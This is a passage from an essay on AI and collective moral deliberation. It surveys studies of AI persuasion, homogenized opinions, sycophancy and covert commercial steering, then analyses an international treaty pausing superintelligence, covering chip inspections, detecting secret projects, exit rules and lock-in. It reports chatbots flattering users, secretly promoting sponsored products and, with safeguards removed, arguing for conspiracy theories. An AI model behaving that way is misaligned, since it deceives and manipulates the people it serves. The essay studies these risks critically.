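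These people were judging a description, whereas people who used the Habermas Machine often said they liked the process, so experience may reduce the distrust. But they had already agreed to take part, and organizers have to persuade people who have never used such a system.

AI may also help people accept decisions they dislike. Fulay and colleagues ran an experiment with 181 online workers on questions such as whether to raise the American minimum wage to $30 an hour. Some used a display that showed other people's positions and played recordings of their experiences, which an AI interviewer had collected. All participants saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who used the display considered the decisions more legitimate and reported more trust in the process, but they were not consistently more willing to engage with people they disagreed with. Their votes did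 not affect any law, and the experiment did not compare AI with human facilitators. The improvement may have come mainly from hearing other people's voices.

In the German survey, respondents who saw large benefits in AI had little or no objection to AI-run deliberation, while those who saw large risks were put off. An AI-run assembly on automation could therefore underrepresent people who are wary of AI, on the question where their views matter most. Suppose half the public is wary, and 4 percent of wary people accept an invitation, compared with 5 percent of everyone else. Only about 44 percent of the volunteers would then be wary. Organizers could balance attitudes to AI in the second lottery and offer a human facilitator to anyone who wants one.

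## Does AI persuasion undermine deliberation?

An AI mediator such as the Habermas Machine takes no side, but a campaign or a company can use similar models to argue for one. Christiano worried that persuasion would limit how far deliberation can be decoupled from competition, and researchers have since run large experiments on how much AI can change people's minds.

### AI against expert persuaders

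*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with skilled human persuaders. In three of the four experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Participants did not know whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

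The human experts had several advantages. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
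| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 12.9 |

In coaching, the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their old conversations, but they improved so little that it could have been chance. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for seven years raised it by less than 7 pence.

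After five to ten months, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the humans' effect, and they found no effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were also paid volunteers typing to strangers. Outside the study, a campaign may struggle to get 15 minutes of a voter's attention, and a friend might persuade her better than any stranger.

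### Volume and accuracy

AI's persuasive lead seems to come mainly from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation under these limits and 37 without them.

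The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. If a listener needed five minutes to check each claim, checking one 14-minute conversation with the unrestricted AI would take about three hours.

In an earlier, much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence raised its average persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Giving it information about the person added only about 0.4 points.

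The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. But telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. The false claims therefore look more like a by-product of making so many claims than the reason people changed their minds.

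Deliberation needs people to hear relevant facts from the other side, and AI can supply them. But a side can also gain ground by making more claims than its listeners can check, even when the other side has the better argument.

### False beliefs, corrected and created

The same ability can help people abandon false beliefs. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied AI conversations with Americans who believed conspiracy theories, and removed possible causes of the AI's success one at a time. The conversations still worked when the researchers told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, or halved the length of its replies, and a single tailored message also worked. The effect weakened substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without evidence or argument.

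These people were responding to reasons, which is encouraging for deliberation. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that AI can also reduce conspiracy beliefs right after a crisis, when there is still little evidence to correct them with.

AI can also spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when arguing against it. The ordinary version was about equally effective in both directions.

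The AI was somewhat better at arguing against the conspiracy theory than for it, moving 16 percent of people at least 40 points when it argued against the theory and 7 percent when it argued for it. But participants rated the AI that promoted conspiracies as more informative, and came away trusting AI more. The same method can therefore weaken or strengthen belief in conspiracies, depending largely on who writes the instructions.

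AI can also reduce hostility without changing anyone's position. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes chatbots that posed as supporters of a political party. Polarization fell when a chatbot from the participant's own party disagreed with them, or one from the other party agreed. Disagreement from their own party's chatbot worked mainly by making people feel less warm toward their own side, which is not entirely desirable.

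### Views that grow alike

A slower danger is that if millions of people consult the same few models, their opinions may become more alike, even without anyone trying to persuade them. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which models reproduce common patterns of language, people absorb them, and the patterns become still more common.

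Some of the clearest evidence comes from a study of writing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use AI. Essays that took neither side were nearly 70 percent more common among people who relied heavily on AI. But those people chose to rely on it, so they may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

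A second test avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues had models from three companies edit 86 essays that students had written in 2021 about self-driving cars. The students' own revisions had been small and varied. The models made larger changes that pushed the essays in much the same direction, even when asked only to correct the grammar. One student had written that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars, and a model asked to fix the grammar added "until we can implement them efficiently".

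Models can also shift moral opinions. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people talked to a chatbot that followed either utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, or deontology, which judges them by duties and rules. Each group moved toward its chatbot's theory by roughly 0.7 standard deviations compared with a control group. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found changes that lasted two weeks, but only 47 participants remained by then.

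Ordinary models have moral leanings, even though they don't follow a single moral theory. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that, compared with Americans, most models put more weight on care and fairness relative to authority, loyalty and sanctity. Larger models differed more from Americans. Heavy use could therefore plausibly push a whole population toward the same leanings. These experiments don't show that this has happened, and researchers would probably have to follow users of different models for years to find out.

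Even modest convergence could matter to an assembly. If *n* people's judgments contain errors of similar size, with a correlation ρ between any two people's errors, then averaging their judgments reduces error only as much as averaging this number of independent ones:

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If the judgments of 100 members have a correlation of 0.1, they carry about as much information as nine independent judgments. Members who had all prepared with the same model might agree quickly and take this as a sign that they were right. Convergence is harmless, or even good, when people agree because they have all learned something true, but the members could not tell from their agreement alone whether this had happened.

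### Advice that flatters

People also ask AI about their own conduct, and it often tells them what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged every poster in the sample to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time on average.

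In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI. Those who talked to a flattering version rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, than those who talked to a non-flattering one. They were also about half a point less willing to make amends.

The longer-term evidence is mixed. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Those who discussed personal problems with a flattering AI became nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than users of a neutral AI were.

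But they spent as much time with others and showed no loss of intellectual humility. In a separate study, a single conversation with a flattering AI didn't increase how much people blamed the other person in a conflict. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that a flattering chatbot moved people's decisions toward the middle, though many had feared it would make them more extreme.

Deferring to an assistant is a different problem from enjoying its praise. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that moral advice swayed people even when it came without an argument. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), advice with reasons influenced people about as much as pressure from other people did, and unexplained advice influenced them less. But many participants who received reasons mentioned the AI's intellectual superiority in interviews, so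 the reasons may have worked partly by making it look authoritative. Someone who adopts a conclusion this way has little to say when another member of an assembly asks her to defend it. A three-week trial is too short to show whether people gradually stop working out moral questions for themselves.

### The business of advice

Companies can profit from both flattery and steering. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, 55 percent chose to continue with the flattering one. Cheng and colleagues found that people also rated flattering answers as better and placed more trust in the AI that gave them. A developer that earns money by keeping users, or trains its models on their ratings, therefore has a reason to build an adviser that pleases them.

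A developer that earns money from sales has a reason to steer its users' choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22 percent of people chose a sponsored book. The share was 27 percent with a chatbot that merely listed those books first, and 61 percent with a chatbot instructed to promote them. Only 22 percent of people who used the chatbot with those instructions noticed any bias.

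A rough calculation shows why companies could be tempted to steer customers. Active persuasion led to about 34 more sponsored choices per 100 customers than listing sponsored books first. If a tenth of the 22 customers who noticed bias left for good, the company would lose about two customers. Steering would then be profitable unless a customer was worth more than about 15 sponsored sales.

People may be more careful about their values than about a cheap e-book, but they may ask the same assistant about both. Competition between developers could reward honest advice if users could recognize it and preferred it, but these experiments suggest that many users either can't recognize it or don't prefer it.

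### Defences

Disclosure has done poorly in direct tests. When Salvi and colleagues warned people that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelled those books "Sponsored", 56 percent still chose one, compared with 61 percent without disclosure, a difference that could have been chance. Telling conspiracy believers about the AI's aim didn't stop it from changing their beliefs either, though in that case the change benefited them. Disclosure is still worthwhile because it lets people refuse the conversation and lets others hold the sponsor responsible, but it offers little protection to people who go ahead with the conversation.

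Requiring accuracy worked much better. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, about two-thirds less than without that instruction, and debunked them about as well as before. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. Correcting the false claims in a later conversation also brought belief below its starting level.

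Moral questions are harder to protect this way, because an adviser could argue for or against a cap on automation using only accurate claims and leaving out inconvenient facts.

An assembly could also limit how much an AI may write. Restricting the AI to human length and speed was enough to remove its advantage over the coached debaters. But members would then get less information from it, and campaigns outside the assembly would have no reason to follow the limit.

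The experiments provide only indirect evidence about the other defences. Consulting several independent models should help against a single company's agenda, because rival companies are unlikely to share all their sponsors. It would help less against leanings that the models share, since models from three companies pushed the student essays in the same direction. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) compares writers with no AI, one general assistant or two specialized ones, and researchers could adapt that design to moral questions.

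Lawmakers could give AI advisers a duty to users like the one lawyers owe clients. A ban on hidden commissions would remove much of the reason to steer users. Flattery is harder to ban because users like it and may say it serves them well. Regulators would have to define the duty by what users would want after reflection. They could test advisers on conflicts where the user is clearly at fault. The duty would also need to include some honesty toward people other than the user.

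Personal information added less than half a point to the persuasive effect in the 2025 study, so only banning campaigns from tailoring their messages during a deliberation would achieve little. An effective ban would have to cover persuasive AI conversations in general, including those that correct false beliefs or help a small charity compete with a rich opponent.

Organizers could plausibly enforce such a rule for 100 assembly members, much as courts keep outsiders from lobbying a jury, but enforcing it for a whole electorate would be far harder. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one by having a second model pick its most convincing replies.

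Evidence that persuasion fades gives some indirect support for periods of discussion without AI. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If an assembly spent the last month before its vote without AI, the effect of members' earlier conversations with it might fall by about 60 percent. During that month, however, members would have to rely on each other for information, some of which would be wrong.

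The order in which members work may matter as much as the length of the break. They could write down their own opinions before consulting any AI, to keep their starting points independent. They could then use AI to check facts and find objections, and discuss and vote without it. This would use AI for what it did best in the experiments, supplying relevant evidence, and give members time to find out whether they could defend their conclusions themselves.

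## Can a period of deliberation be enforced, and can it be ended?

An assembly can limit its own members' use of AI, but only an agreement that also binds rival countries could stop them from building more powerful AI while the assembly deliberates. The most detailed proposal for one is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The treaty is meant to keep anyone from building a superintelligence that kills everyone, and moral deliberation would be at most a by-product. But it would halt a race between great powers, possibly for decades, so it faces most of the problems that an enforced period of deliberation would.

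### What to hold back

The draft bans AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no approval, and people could keep using existing AI systems. In a shorter version published in 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues say they set the limits low because nobody can reliably predict when an AI will become dangerous.

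Limits on computing would not be enough for long, because the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, few enough that nobody would have to report the run. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as teaching or publishing it. This ban conflicts with the free inquiry that a period of deliberation depends on, though it covers a narrow part of one field.

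The treaty would also do little for the country that wants to cap automation while its citizens decide how far to take it. Firms could keep replacing workers with existing AI, and inspectors who can count large clusters of chips would find it much harder to check how millions of firms use software. A treaty can therefore protect deliberation about superintelligence more easily than deliberation about automating work.

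### Who takes part

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A pause therefore has to cover every country that could build advanced AI. The draft pressures countries to join by denying AI chips to those that don't.

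Far fewer countries would make the decisions. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, and each could veto any decision. Other members could recommend changes and sometimes join the discussion. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the Council might never grow beyond these two. Two governments can act quickly, and no such treaty could work without them, but their countries contain only about a fifth of the world's people. That makes the Council a poor body for deciding what humanity should value, though it may be a reasonable one for running inspections. It could instead keep the limits in place while a much larger body, perhaps made up of citizens' assemblies from many countries, deliberated.

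That larger body's decisions would also affect future people and animals, who cannot speak for themselves. Guardians could speak for them, but a guardian's own politics would influence what she said. Suppose an assembly of 100 reserved 20 seats for guardians. A faction with 40 of the 80 ordinary seats would need only 11 guardians for a majority, so parties would fight over who appointed them. It would be safer to let guardians present evidence, demand written answers and request a delay, but not vote.

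AI systems can speak for themselves, but Goldstein and Salib's proposal to deny votes to AIs that only serve an owner makes sense here too. AIs that may have interests of their own could start with a right to be heard but no vote, and the assembly could give them one later. In the meantime, animals and AIs would have to rely on the conscience of the people who vote.

### Why a rival would cheat

A country that secretly resumed AI development while everyone else waited could gain an enormous lead. Let *G* be what it gains if it succeeds, *P* the penalty if others catch it in time, and *B* the benefits of the agreement that it would then lose. If others catch it with probability *d*, it does better by keeping the agreement when

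$$d > \frac{G}{G+P+B}$$

If cheating brings a gain of 100, the penalty is 50 and there are no shared benefits, others would have to catch more than two-thirds of cheats to deter them. If the agreement also brought benefits worth 50, catching just over half would be enough. If the penalty then rose to 250, catching just over a quarter would be enough. Verification, penalties and shared gains can therefore partly substitute for one another.

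*G* depends on what leaders believe. MIRI's team thinks everyone would lose a race to superintelligence, and a leader who agreed would not be tempted to cheat. But researchers would spend the pause trying to make superintelligence safe, and the closer they came, the more a country could gain by building it first. A pause that depended on fear of extinction might therefore collapse once that fear faded, before people had decided what they wanted superintelligence to do.

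*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower. Cooperation can last if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But if computing power keeps growing during the pause, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other country less time to respond. In Gan's calibration, verified safety research by both countries extends cooperation to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These periods depend on the model's assumptions, but they are far shorter than the centuries Ord had in mind. MIRI's draft is meant to make cooperation last longer by controlling both chips and research.

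### Finding a secret project

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into three tasks. Governments must keep people from acquiring computing capacity outside the control regime, find any such capacity that already exists, and keep controlled capacity from leaving the regime.

Under MIRI's draft, monitors would track new chips as factories produced them. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to declared sites open to inspectors. Even at full speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small cluster outside these sites would be of limited use to anyone trying to cheat. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips, partly by monitoring electricity use, and governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors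 could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country.

A serious weakness of these inspections is that the Council must approve each one unanimously, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Each country would also run its own intelligence operation, which would partly compensate. The team modelled the inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a better rule. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. A two-member council could achieve something similar by letting either member order an inspection.

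Hidden research is harder to find than hidden chips, because a few people with ordinary computers might make an important discovery. The draft suggests interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organizations. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical researchers, so governments could plausibly keep track of many of them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance and considers the likely automation of AI research. If AI systems did most of the research, inspectors would have fewer people to interview, and fewer people could blow the whistle.

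Chips that recorded their own use would make inspectors' work easier. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals depend on such chips and other technical tools that are not yet good enough for governments to rely on. MIRI's draft would therefore start with inspectors who have physical access to the chips.

Suppose inspectors have an even chance each year of finding a hidden project. They would catch a three-year project 87.5 percent of the time, but a one-year project only half the time. With a gain of 100 for finishing undetected, a penalty of 50 for being caught and no shared benefits, that would deter the longer project but not the shorter one. Faster algorithms would therefore weaken deterrence by shortening projects, even if inspectors were just as effective as before.

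### Penalties and shared gains

Under MIRI's draft, a country suspected of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The Council could then impose more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could act alone, by sabotaging computers, seizing chips or bombing data centres. The target could be another member, a country that had never joined or one that had left. The member taking action would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop once the threat had ended.

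Such threats might well deter a small country, but they are much less credible against a nuclear power, which could retaliate. If others would impose a penalty of 250 only one time in five, the expected penalty for cheating is 50. The United States and China would probably each find it more believable that the other would respond to cheating by resuming development too, which would end whatever both were gaining from the pause.

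The draft's commentary also mentions chips that stop working unless several countries keep approving their licences. Governments could then punish cheating without attacking anyone. But a government that could switch off another country's computers could also blackmail that country.

Members would gain access to permitted AI infrastructure, and outsiders would lose access. A treaty could also guarantee each member a minimum share of the later wealth from AI, like the promise between rivals that Christiano considered. Delegates to a convention like MacAskill's could draft the treaty. The guarantee would make a lead in AI less valuable, but it would be as hard to enforce as that promise between rivals.

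### Who may declare it over

Suppose 20 blocs of countries must all consent before a pause can end, and each consents independently with probability 0.9. The chance that all 20 consent is only 12 percent, so the unanimity rule could keep a pause in place when nearly every bloc wants to end it. Suppose instead that the pause expires unless the blocs renew it every ten years, and each renewal has a 0.9 chance of passing. The chance that it gets through ten renewals, and so lasts a century, is 35 percent. Under this rule, the pause would probably end within a century, whether or not people had finished deliberating.

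Rules between these two can do better. The table shows how often 20 independent blocs would end the pause in a single vote.

| Votes needed to end it | Each consents with probability 0.5 | With probability 0.7 | With probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 of 20 | 41% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 16 of 20 | Under 1% | 24% | 96% |
| 18 of 20 | Under 1% | 4% | 68% |
| All 20 | Under 1% | Under 1% | 12% |

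Requiring 16 votes would usually keep the pause going when support for ending it was lukewarm, and end it when support was overwhelming. Real blocs influence each other, so the rule would distinguish these cases less sharply. They would also vote strategically. A bloc that had fallen behind might withhold its consent until it caught up, or sell its vote, and a unanimity rule would let every bloc do this.

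A unanimity rule favors whatever happens by default when the blocs disagree. If all 20 had to consent to each renewal, the pause would have only a 12 percent chance of surviving its first decade. The voting rule could instead change over time. A treaty might require 18 votes to end the pause in its first 20 years and 16 in the next 20, and after that let it expire unless 11 blocs voted to renew it. This would make it harder for impatient members to end the pause early and reduce the risk of the permanent regime that Hanson fears. Members could also lift the limits one at a time, starting with the steps easiest to reverse.

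MIRI's draft agreement has no end date. Members would review it every three years, but only a unanimous Council could change it. If the United States and China each had a 0.9 chance of agreeing to end the pause, both would agree 81 percent of the time. Agreement would be far more likely than with 20 vetoes, but every other country would have to accept the decision. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and other countries could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. The right to withdraw would therefore be of very little use to a country that wanted to resume development.

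Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the limits, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement that the methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares possible conditions for relaxing such limits. Everyone can verify that a fixed date has arrived, but its arrival is weak evidence that AI has become safe. Progress in safety research is a better guide but easier to dispute. If relaxing the limits required a record free of serious AI accidents, anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed specified what would end the whole agreement.

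Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. After extraordinary events, a member could withdraw with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. This would give the member time to respond if a country outside the agreement was catching up.

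MIRI's pause would continue until the United States and China agreed to stop it, while Finke's would need fresh agreement after a few years to continue. If superintelligence would otherwise kill everyone, MIRI's default is safer. A pause for moral deliberation should probably have an end date, because no test can show that people have finished thinking about their values. Repeated surveys might show that opinions had stopped changing, but that could also mean people had grown used to the world they lived in. If the pause had to be renewed, those who wanted more time would have to persuade the others again.

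### Lock-in and dominant institutions

A period of deliberation can outlast its planned end date. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons originally had a 25-year term, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could make some institutions durable enough to last for millions of years.

Institutions often drift from their founders' aims because people die, change their minds or want other things. With AGI, founders could preserve minds that would judge new situations by the original values. They could store copies in many places and use digital error correction to keep them accurate. AI systems could also do all the institution's work, including policing, so it would no longer depend on people who might stop supporting it.

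The AIs might drift as they learned. The institution could then consult fresh copies of the originals, or follow the majority of many copies. If each of 15 copies independently had a 10 percent chance of drifting, a majority would drift about three times in 100,000. A majority vote would not help if the same new argument persuaded every copy, but an institution determined never to change could forbid the AIs from pursuing that line of thought.

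The institution would also have to survive outside threats. Finnveden and colleagues think an AI civilization could survive almost any natural disaster on Earth. If the institution had uncontested military and economic power, it could watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building a rival. Finnveden and colleagues are least certain that designers could remove every internal source of drift. They claim only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone will build one.

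They add that an institution could be stable against everything except voting or moral reflection. A long reflection would need something like this, to protect the process while leaving its conclusions open. The institution could also start by securing a few decades of stability and become more stable as its technology improved, so its members might never make a single decision to lock anything in.

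Goldstein and Salib reply that the argument presupposes a "dominant institution", and that no such institution has ever existed. Elections, the separation of powers and individual rights are meant to prevent anyone from becoming that powerful. Groups with different values can already make commitments through contracts and laws, so Goldstein and Salib see no clear reason for these groups to want an unbreakable bargain enforced by AI.

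This is a good reason to doubt that liberal societies would choose such an institution, but it doesn't show that one is infeasible. It also applies better within countries than between them. The power of other countries, rather than elections, stops one country from dominating the rest, and AGI could upset that balance. Finnveden and colleagues also suggest that values might stabilize without a dominant institution if people stopped ageing, technology stopped changing, and everyone's AI was equally good at gaining influence for its owner. Christiano's proposal to let AIs compete while people deliberate could produce much the same result if it worked perfectly.

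### Would enforcing a pause create one?

MIRI's coalition would not be a dominant institution at first. It would have no army, and its leading members would pay for it and could dismiss its director. The ban on AGI would also keep it from replacing its human staff with perfectly loyal machines. Most importantly, the United States and China would be watching each other. But if they stopped being rivals, they could use their control of chips to suppress other countries, which could do little about it.

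Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the monitoring of chips and researchers. They think the current race is more dangerous, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a strong reason to prefer a pause to a race, but decades of monitoring could still do serious harm.

The greatest danger may come when the pause ends. One condition Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting the limits is a single, globally monitored AI project. That project might be the first body with AGI, and it would have no rivals. Finke warns that such a project could become powerful compared with any one member state. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* still recommends a monopoly, modelled on the international satellite organization Intelsat. It would be designed to keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship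 and, where possible, to avoid locking in major decisions. Several projects that could inspect and halt each other would be less likely to produce a dominant institution, but they would bring back some of the competition.

The risk also depends on how long the pause must last. If enforcement by mutually suspicious rivals had a 1 percent chance of failing each year, the pause would have a 74 percent chance of lasting 30 years but almost no chance of lasting 1,000. An even chance of lasting 1,000 years would require a yearly risk of about 0.07 percent. Rivals who watch each other could plausibly protect a few decades of deliberation. A pause of thousands of years would probably require something close to a dominant institution, and people would have to trust it to give up its power when the deliberation ended.
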